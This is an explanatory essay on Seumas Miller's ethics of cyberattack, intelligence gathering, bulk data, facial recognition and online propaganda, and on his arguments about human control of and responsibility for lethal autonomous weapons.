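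Miller and Bossomaier keep the principles of self-defence, necessity, proportionality and discrimination, the last of which forbids deliberately harming the innocent. They add two principles of reciprocity. The retrospective principle lets a state respond in kind to unjustified attacks, provided it has a legitimate political purpose and is protecting its national security. The prospective principle permits retaliation that is likely to bring about an agreement under international law, after which such attacks would be rare. They expect that agreement to take a long time, though they think an agreement to spare critical infrastructure might come sooner.

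Reciprocity is hard to apply here because tit-for-tat works only if each side knows who attacked it and why, which covert attacks are designed to hide. If the victim retaliates against the wrong country, it starts a second conflict. If it retaliates secretly against the right one, the attacker may not realise that it was a response. Miller and Bossomaier say that investigators are getting better at tracing attacks, and that motive and opportunity count as evidence along with computer forensics. But even after identifying the attacker, the victim has to make clear to it that the retaliation was a response, while being prepared to deny responsibility.

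Miller and Bossomaier also make an exception to the principle of discrimination, allowing states to target innocent people deliberately in some circumstances, but only with "soft", non-lethal cyberweapons. Yet they say that an attack on a power grid would mostly hurt the sick, the poor, the very old and the very young, and could kill some of them. The exception therefore weakens the principle more than it first appears to, because a weapon aimed at software can still kill people. A state that relies on the exception needs to know what the software keeps running.

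### The ethics of intelligence gathering

Some philosophers have modelled an ethics of spying, called "just intelligence theory", on just war theory. It allows a state to gather intelligence only against a threat to its security, under a legitimate authority and as a last resort, among other conditions. In *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis*, Miller (2021) thinks this is a useful start but mostly a bad fit. War should be a last resort, but a government needs intelligence to decide whether to fight at all, so gathering it should be a first resort. Intelligence work also has no end date and is usually less harmful in itself than killing people.

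A further difference is that spies don't know in advance what they will find. In Miller's example, an intelligence unit persuades a member of a terrorist group to find out whether the group can build a radiological bomb. The group can't, and it murders the informant for asking. In hindsight there was no threat and he didn't need to die, but the unit could learn that only by sending him, so any moral assessment made beforehand was bound to be incomplete.

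National security is the purpose that justifies all this, and Miller limits it to serious threats to the state or to its fundamental political, military or criminal justice institutions. He does not extend it to the national interest, because a country might have an interest in conquering its neighbour.

He also takes the principle of necessity apart. Suppose an officer could learn what she needs about a suspect either from phone metadata, such as the numbers called and the times of calls, or from cameras hidden in his home. Strictly speaking, neither method is necessary, because the other would do. We still think that she should use the metadata, so the principle must contain something more than the rule that one should take effective means to one's ends. Miller argues that it also contains a principle of minimising harm, and that whose harm counts depends on the institution:

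| Activity | End | Whose harm to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting a battle | Winning it | Bystanders, but not necessarily enemy soldiers |
| Police use of lethal force | Preserving life | Suspects, bystanders and officers |
| Domestic intelligence | Information about threats | Targets and bystanders, and also officers or informants working undercover |

Proportionality is a separate test. If a police officer can stop a fleeing pickpocket only by shooting him, a shot in the leg may be necessary and the least harmful option, but it is still disproportionate to the theft. The principle of discrimination is less strict in intelligence work than in war. An intelligence officer may sometimes deceive a terrorist's innocent sister to get information about him, but a soldier may never deliberately kill her.

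Michael Collins objected in a 2021 reply that Miller had kept the "war footing" of just intelligence theory by concentrating too much on what intelligence is for. Collins would start with the political theories that limit everything a government does, and therefore with neutral rules and procedures fixed in advance. He also thought that tying collection to a known purpose would rule out preparatory work done before anyone knows what the threat is.

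Miller (2022), in *National Security Intelligence Ethics*, replies that he had rejected just intelligence theory and said that police work against terrorists doesn't fit a war model. This seems a fair complaint. He adds that purposes can be as general as "find out about threats to national security", which leaves plenty of room for preparatory work. He thinks procedures can't replace purposes, because we need to know what an agency is for before we can say what its officers may do.

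Miller moves closer to Collins than he acknowledges on whether knowledge is an end in itself. Collins had treated it as one. In 2021 Miller wrote that intelligence gathering is not an end in itself and that its end point is information somebody can act on, but in 2022 he wrote that intelligence officers should seek knowledge both for its own sake and for use. The two statements can be reconciled if the first is about the agency's work as a whole and the second is about its officers' attitude to the truth. That attitude is surely important, because officers who care only about pleasing politicians may end up, like some of Stalin's, selecting evidence to fit what their masters want to hear.

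Collins has a stronger case for preferring rules than Miller allows. Miller calls "national security" notoriously ill-defined, and an officer who sincerely believes in that purpose may be the most tempted to stretch it. Miller does accept human rights as limits on what agencies may do. It is probably best to use purposes to write the rules and then hold officers to those rules, even when breaking one would serve the purpose.

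Miller and four colleagues developed his alternative to just intelligence theory in *The Ethics of National Security Intelligence Institutions*. Ford (2025) reviews the book in *Truth Telling, Trust, and Just Intelligence Theory* and rejects the impression that secrecy exempts intelligence from ethics.

### Bulk data

Bulk data is the hardest case for these principles because most of it concerns people under no suspicion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a US court let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, later revealed this and a second programme, PRISM, which also collected the contents of messages.

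Miller separates the decision to set up a bulk database from each operation that uses it. A single counter-terrorism operation might not need such a database, but many operations in a short time might. Even when the database is justified, not every search of it is. As evidence of necessity, he cites a 2016 report by David Anderson, then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, which found that alternatives to bulk powers were often less effective, more dangerous, more intrusive, slower or more expensive. Miller notes that this is a weak sense of "necessary", since a bulk power can qualify just because the alternative is more expensive.

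Anderson didn't address proportionality, and Miller doesn't offer a formula for it. The benefits may be specific, such as a foiled attack, while the harms build up gradually as the state gains power over citizens and the public loses trust in it. This makes each new database easy to approve, even if nobody would have approved all of them together.

Miller argues that an agency collecting data in bulk intentionally overrides innocent people's privacy, which may be justifiable but needs a justification. He is replying to an argument, which he reports but does not rely on, that bulk collection barely affects innocent people. On that argument, a machine filters anonymous records, humans see only the records it selects, and the selection itself gives reasonable suspicion.

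Miller and Bossomaier therefore also require the public's consent. Citizens might accept a police database of fingerprints from everyone arrested but refuse one of DNA, even if both were equally necessary and proportionate, and the police would then have to do without the DNA database. Some innocent people will never trust the government enough to consent, and Miller and Bossomaier think that the consent of the vast majority, together with the need for security, may override their objection. Consent then resembles ordinary democratic approval, which is worth having but gives a distrusted minority little protection.

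They are stricter about companies. If people need a search engine and every good one requires their personal data, they haven't genuinely consented to hand it over. For their consent to be genuine, they would need a decent, reasonably priced alternative that didn't require the data.

### Facial recognition

In *The Ethical Application of Biometric Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), Marcus Smith and Miller consider how to reconcile security with privacy, autonomy and democratic accountability. Miller and Bossomaier argue that a person's face is part of her identity, so she should normally control images of it. Clearview AI, an American company, gathered billions of facial images from the internet without the consent of people who had posted photographs for their friends. It used the images to build a search tool that police have used to identify strangers.

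Miller worries most about function creep, in which data collected for one purpose is gradually used for others. This has already happened with phone metadata, which a few counter-terrorism agencies had at first and many governments now use widely. It could go further with facial recognition. Once cameras, tax records and phone data are linked, officials can track someone who has done nothing suspicious, and each new link may look like a small step.

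Miller and Bossomaier propose safeguards to prevent this. Police would need a specific and serious purpose, not just a general appeal to public safety, and would have to justify each linking of databases separately. Parliament should debate and legislate for the system, courts should review its use, and the state should not monitor people it has no reason to suspect.

A hypothetical example shows why the false-match rate matters. Police scan 1,000,000 faces in a city, 10 of which belong to suspects, with software that wrongly matches an innocent face 0.1% of the time. The software flags about 1,000 innocent people (0.001 × 999,990). Even if it finds all 10 suspects, only about 1% of the people it flags are suspects. A match is then a reason to look at a photograph more carefully, but hardly a reason to arrest anyone. Reducing the false-match rate to 0.001% would cut the innocent matches to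 about 10, and about half of all matches would be correct.

The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt that a machine match alone is enough for reasonable suspicion. Whether a match is enough depends on the error rate and on how rare suspects are in the crowd, and a police force that doesn't know both can't say how reliable its matches are.

Smith and Miller later proposed that the purposes of institutions should guide the regulation of technology. On this view, which Miller and Bossomaier share, we should judge a technology mainly by what it contributes to an institution's proper purpose. Facial recognition may help police provide security, within the limits that rights impose. A supermarket exists to supply goods at a reasonable price, and tracking customers' faces contributes little to that. The theory is good at ruling out uses like the supermarket's. It is less help with the police, because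 nearly any kind of surveillance can contribute something to security, so restrictions on police use have to come mainly from rights.

European Union law in 2026 meets some of these demands. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions that include searching for missing people, preventing a terrorist attack and finding suspects in serious crimes. For these uses, police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. These limits come close to Miller's requirement of a specific purpose, though the ban on live use doesn't cover later searches of recorded footage. Lawmakers could also cause function creep by adding exceptions one at a time.

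### Propaganda and free speech

Miller and Bossomaier define cybersecurity broadly enough to cover disinformation, hate speech and foreign propaganda as well as data theft. In a 2024 lecture based on their work, Miller gives two cases from American politics. Cambridge Analytica, a firm that worked for Donald Trump's campaign, gained illegitimate access to the data of 50 million Facebook users. The Internet Research Agency, which had links to Russia, used fake accounts to spread false or misleading content that 126 million people saw on Facebook.

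Miller traces the problem to the purpose of social media companies. Universities and news organisations are epistemic institutions, meaning that their main purpose is knowledge. A social media company mainly aims to get people to spend more time looking at advertisements, and its algorithms promote sensational material because it keeps them looking. But the company also runs a public forum that democracies have come to depend on. Miller thinks the forum's purpose should override the company's commercial interests.

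Miller would require large platforms to hold a licence and make them legally liable for the content they carry. Each platform would have to give news organisations and universities an independent place, funded by advertising, and these institutions would be liable for their own content. Account holders would register with an independent authority, and people who regularly address very large audiences (perhaps 100,000 followers) on public policy would have to use their real names. He would also remove Russian and Chinese state accounts.

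Miller argues that an independent fact-checking authority could order a platform to remove legal content if it met two conditions. It must be demonstrably false or otherwise fall below minimum standards of evidence, and somebody must have significantly amplified it with bots, fake accounts or covert targeting of vulnerable people. Many people will object that this violates free speech, but Miller distinguishes talking to a neighbour, which everyone has a right to do, from addressing millions. Access to mass media has always been scarce, and newspapers have long had editors and legal liability. He concludes that nobody has a right to multiply a message by these methods.

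The two conditions make this much narrower than a ban on falsehood, and they partly answer John Stuart Mill's objection that censors are fallible. A mistaken person who posts honestly to her followers is safe from removal unless someone else uses bots to repeat what she wrote. Both conditions are then met, and she may lose her post through no fault of her own. An opponent could do this deliberately to get her post removed. Removing the bots and leaving the post would be better, and would also respect Miller's own distinction between speaking and amplifying.

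Miller says that the members of a political community have a joint right to decide whether to hear foreign states through mass media, though each person may still listen through other channels. A majority could therefore close the main channel to a minority who wanted to hear what Russia was saying, perhaps to argue against it. Labelling foreign propaganda with its source would deal with the deception and leave people free to listen.

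The register of account holders is the weakest of his proposals. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for the US constitution in a series of newspaper essays signed "Publius", and Miller's rule would have required them to use their names if they had enough readers. He makes an exception for dissidents under authoritarian governments. But a democracy can become authoritarian, and its new rulers would inherit a database linking every account to something like a driver's licence. At first, police could consult it only with a warrant, to identify people who had broken the law. Miller's own account of function creep gives good reason to doubt that its use would remain so limited.

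## Machine agency and autonomous weapons, 2016 to 2025

Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that, once programmed and activated, can locate, identify, track and destroy targets without further human intervention. According to a 2021 UN report that he cites, a Kargu 2 drone attacked soldiers in Libya without such intervention in 2020. He points out that facial recognition could help an armed drone find and kill a person without anyone checking the match. Police officers using the same technology can check the photograph before arresting anyone.

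In *Shooting to Kill* (2016), his book on the use of lethal force by police and soldiers, Miller discusses how the principles of necessity, proportionality and discrimination, which he also applies to cyberattacks, limit killing in war. He argues that applying them takes moral judgement, so war is unlike chess, which has a fixed board, exact rules and a finite set of moves. How much risk to civilians is proportionate, for example, depends partly on how important it is to win the battle, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

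### Why Miller denies that machines are agents

Miller (2023) argued in *Robots, Institutional Roles and Collective Ends* that robots are neither rational nor moral agents. A longer paper, published online in December 2024, develops the argument and returns to his piano example. Two robots could lift a piano onto a truck, each adjusting to the other. Miller calls what they do "doings" instead of actions, because robots have no beliefs or intentions that they could become conscious of. A robot's doing serves a function that somebody programmed into it, whereas a person acts for an end.

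Miller therefore allows that a robot could fill a simple organisational role, such as moving furniture around a warehouse. He denies that it could fill an institutional role such as a soldier's, partly because robots, unlike people, choose only means and not their ultimate ends. Institutions continually have to work out what their ends require. In 1945, for example, American leaders had to decide what would count as winning the war, and whether to drop atomic bombs to achieve it. Miller thinks this decision was too unusual for a machine to have learned how to make it from past cases.

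This argument excludes machines from the roles that set an institution's ends, but most soldiers don't set those ends either. Schieman observes in *The Soldier's Share* that soldiers fight for the ends of a political community, so their ends are not strictly their own. The case against robot soldiers has to depend mainly on Miller's other argument, that a soldier's role carries moral rights and duties. A robot cares about nothing, including itself. It can comply with a rule against killing civilians, but it can't be motivated by the fact that killing them is wrong. It also can't justify itself to a court or suffer punishment.

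### Uniforms, rifles and moral proxies

In 2010 the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued for building ethical autonomy into unmanned weapons. Miller replies that a machine can't detect innocence, so its programmers have to use a moral proxy, meaning a physical feature the machine can detect. "Do not kill the innocent" might become a rule against firing at any biped unless it is carrying a rifle and wearing a blue uniform.

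The proxy may work fairly well when both armies wear uniforms, as international law requires, but it works badly against terrorists and spies, who try to look like everyone else. Terrorists and spies are also too few for machine learning to find reliable patterns, and they can change their behaviour once they know which patterns the machine uses. Where a pattern is reliable, as with uniforms, people usually know it already and don't need AI to discover it.

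Miller's other four objections are mostly about turning moral principles into precise rules. Soldiers face conflicts between moral considerations that no clear rule settles. The principles also depend on one another, since a risk to civilians is unnecessary only if the attack that causes it is unnecessary, so a separate rule for discrimination would not work. A rule written for one firefight can't allow for the rest of the war. A principle such as proportionality also requires different things of police in peacetime and soldiers in battle.

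A soldier in a blue uniform with a rifle on his shoulder may be too badly wounded to fight. The rule about uniforms and rifles would still let the machine shoot him, although the laws of war protect him. The programmers could add an exception for people who are lying still, but that would also protect a sniper.

The machine can't make these judgements, so it applies those of the few people who program and deploy it. Miller writes that the Israeli army seems to have used AI targeting in Gaza with an extremely permissive proportionality rule, which put tens of civilians at extreme risk for each terrorist targeted.

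However, one step in Miller's argument doesn't follow. He says that moral properties don't reduce to physical ones, and infers that reliable correlations between them are unlikely. But human soldiers also have to infer innocence from clothes, weapons and behaviour. They may interpret that evidence much better than a machine does, but we would have to test how much better. Schieman attributes to Arkin the suggestion that machines might make better decisions than soldiers, and calls this a serious empirical question. If a machine killed fewer civilians, its lack of moral understanding would be a poor reason to prefer soldiers, though it would still matter for deciding who was responsible.

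### Which of his premises still hold

Miller limits his claims to existing robots, since nobody can test claims about future ones. This is sensible, but it means his premises can go out of date. One premise is that robots lack general intelligence and can do only specialised tasks, governed by precise rules, in limited domains.

That premise no longer holds for AI in general. In September 2026 Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. A computer can check a proof by precise rules, but the agents had no such rules for finding one. The result also weakens Miller's argument from the atomic bomb, because the agents succeeded at something nobody had done before. It somewhat weakens his objections to proxies too, at least where they assume that a machine must follow exact instructions.

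The proof doesn't, however, refute the premise that machines can't recognise moral properties, because a system can solve a problem in mathematics without caring whether anyone lives or dies. The premise would still be hard to confirm, because Miller ties moral judgement to care and emotion, and a machine might give all the right answers without having either. The case for human control is stronger if it also rests on reliability. The agents' proof could be checked before anyone relied on it, but nobody can check a decision to kill that way once the weapon has fired.

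### How much control is enough

Miller grants that a machine controls a weapon if it makes the weapon do things, processes data, selects among options, corrects itself through feedback and works with some independence from other controllers. On his account, human control also requires free will, an understanding of what one is controlling, and the ability to respond to moral reasons. In war, people usually exercise this control jointly, because lawmakers, commanders and operators all help decide how an army uses a weapon.

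Campaigners and governments often demand "meaningful human control" of weapons. Miller notes that this could mean only that the control is effective, or also that the controllers are morally responsible people who use the weapon rightly. He thinks autonomous weapons need the second kind of control.

Some of these weapons can learn, which makes them less predictable, and critics conclude that nobody can meaningfully control them. Miller replies that control is a matter of degree. A weapon may still be under enough control if its designers stop it from learning during a mission, it carries a small payload over a few kilometres, its sensors work well and civilians have long since left the area. He also considers what is at stake, and suggests that a country fighting for its existence, as Ukraine arguably is, may accept more risk. He would prohibit nuclear-armed autonomous weapons outright.

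This is a useful list of things for a commander to check, but Miller sets no threshold. The last item is also easy to abuse, because most governments at war can persuade themselves that their country's survival is at stake. Miller partly recognises this when he calls that item more problematic than the others.

Miller adds a precautionary principle for cases where people don't understand a technology well enough to know whether using it will comply with their other moral principles. Commanders who ignore this principle and deploy a weapon of this kind are, other things being equal, morally responsible for the bad results.

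### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. As Schieman sets out the argument, the engineers and commanders aren't to blame because the machine acted on its own ends, and the machine can't justly be held responsible either. The ethics of war requires that somebody be responsible for unjustified killing, so Sparrow concludes that nobody may use such weapons.

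Miller argues that politicians and commanders are responsible if they deploy a weapon when they know, or should know, that it may kill unpredictably. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew this share the responsibility. In his main example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb by a road. Analysts study close-up drone video and correctly conclude that he is a terrorist laying a bomb, the commander gives the order, and the drone operator fires. In Miller's view, they are jointly morally responsible for the killing and probably deserve praise for it, though the army's rules might make the commander alone institutionally responsible.

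A simpler version has one analyst and one operator, who share the end that the man should die if and only if they know he is laying a bomb. Neither would have this end without the other. Miller then replaces both of them with robots. The firing robot would depend on the identifying robot, but the identifying robot could do its work whether or not anything fired. He concludes that robots might not be capable of genuinely joint doings, although he had allowed that they were in the piano example.

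Schieman also rejects the gap by appealing to commanders' responsibility. Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq, murdered a family after telling several people, including his battalion commander, that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Green was to blame, but so were the superiors who left him on duty. In the same way, a commander who deploys a weapon despite signs that it can't tell civilians from soldiers shares the blame for what it does.

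The hardest case is when everybody takes proper care and the weapon still kills a family. Miller can say that the people who deployed it are responsible but not blameworthy. This concedes much of Sparrow's objection that there is nobody to blame. But an artillery shell can also kill a family despite proper care, so this hardly seems a special reason to ban autonomous weapons. If such accidents kept happening, commanders could no longer claim they were unforeseeable.

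Miller would close any remaining gaps in responsibility by redesigning institutional roles. An army could make a commander answerable in advance for what a weapon does, and someone who takes on that role would acquire moral as well as legal responsibilities. This is fair only if the commander has enough information and authority to keep the weapon from being misused, since otherwise the commander is a scapegoat. Miller also suggests that a whole unit might be criminally liable, with heavier punishment for commanders, but he bases this on the joint responsibility of its members.

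### Three kinds of override

Miller uses a standard distinction between weapons with a human in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon can't attack unless somebody decides it should. For instance, a drone might find a camouflaged vehicle in a forest, but an analyst would verify the target and an operator would start the attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself, but somebody can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation.

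Miller would prohibit out-of-the-loop weapons. He prefers in-the-loop weapons wherever they can do the job, but thinks that some attacks are too fast or too large for them. In general he would allow neither in-the-loop nor on-the-loop weapons outside war zones, though he leaves room for in-the-loop strikes on terrorists in lawless areas. He describes three on-the-loop cases:

| Situation | What people can do | Miller's example |
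|---|---|---|
| There is time to consider each target | Judge each target and override the weapon if necessary | None |
| Very many attackers arrive at once | Stop the weapon before or during the battle, but not judge each target separately | A warship defends itself against a squadron of manned aircraft, with no civilians present |
| One attacker arrives too fast for people to respond, with civilians nearby | Press the override, but without time for a reliable judgement | A suicide bomber is about to deliver a massively destructive bomb to a city |

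The naval case is fairly persuasive. The ship's officers can judge whether they are under attack and whether to let the weapon respond, and they don't need to make a separate moral decision about each aircraft. The weapon might misidentify an ally's aircraft as the enemy's, but people make that mistake too.

The suicide bomber is a much harder case. Miller says that morality requires an informed judgement about this target but that nobody has time to make one. He even supposes that the machine is unlikely to have identified the target correctly, yet he still thinks deploying the weapon could be justified because the bomb would kill so many people.

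As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the target is a bomber, that the bomb would kill 10,000 people, and that destroying the target would kill 50 people whether or not it is a bomber. Firing would prevent 2,000 deaths on average (0.2 × 10,000) and cause 50. But there is an 80% chance that it would kill 50 people without preventing any deaths. People have to decide whether that is acceptable before they switch the weapon on, because they can't decide in the last few seconds.

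An override that nobody has time to use with judgement isn't meaningful control by Miller's standard. He says the people in control should have roles and equipment that let them exercise moral judgement responsibly, and an operator in this case could only guess. Miller's on-the-loop weapons include a delay so that people can intervene, but a delay long enough for proper judgement would let the bomber through. The override might still help if the weapon malfunctioned and kept firing. Otherwise, any meaningful control comes from the commanders' earlier decision about when and where to use the weapon.

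This makes Miller's ban on out-of-the-loop weapons harder to defend. If an earlier decision can provide enough control over a weapon with a useless override, it could sometimes provide enough control over a weapon with no override. Miller says it is very difficult to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override. But an enemy can jam radio signals, and a weapon that had to stay in contact with its operator would then be useless.

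### Wood's defence of weapons without an override

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon even if they can't intervene after launching it. The paper came out online in November 2025, in the same journal as Miller's and a month later. Wood doesn't discuss Miller, but the argument is directly relevant to the ban Miller proposes.

One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or large farm vehicles. A commander could keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander could also program it to switch off after an hour and require matching readings from several sensors before it fires. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out a decision a person has already made. Soldiers control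 a grenade in much the same way, although they can't call it back.

Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, such as software that recommends targets to people who then approve them without much thought. These people are in the loop but may control very little, which is a problem for Miller's preference for in-the-loop weapons. He says analysts need to be able to resist relying too much on AI, but an analyst who has only a few seconds for each target may find that difficult.

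Wood uses a weaker notion of control than Miller. On Wood's view, a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of his gun and is using it negligently. The man has effective control, but not the morally responsible control that Miller wants. Wood also assumes that the people deploying the weapon act in good faith, excludes weapons that learn in the field, and says the argument isn't necessarily a case for using autonomous weapons.

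The value of an override depends largely on how much can change after launch. Little is likely to change during a shell's thirty-second flight. But a weapon that searches for tanks for an hour might come across refugees fleeing on tractors, and somebody should be able to stop it. It would probably be better to ban only weapons that lack an override and search for long periods or over wide areas, rather than every out-of-the-loop weapon. This would keep most of what Miller wants from his ban and fit better with what he says about the suicide bomber.

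### Miller's policy advice

Miller has also taken these arguments to policymakers. He served on the Expert Advisory Group of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched in 2023. According to Charles Sturt University's *Exploring Ethics in a Complex World*, he helped shape the report that the Dutch prime minister launched at the United Nations in September 2025, and presented a policy paper at a Commission meeting in Edinburgh.

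*Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (Miller 2025) is an April 2025 note in the Commission's expert series and does not represent its views. The argument is much the same as in the October paper, but more confident in places. Miller flatly denies in the note that there is a moral responsibility gap, whereas the claim in the October paper is only that there is "arguably" none. The note also covers the warship but not the suicide bomber, so policymakers who read only the note would miss the hardest case for his view of human control.

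Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the November talks in Geneva produced only an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules.
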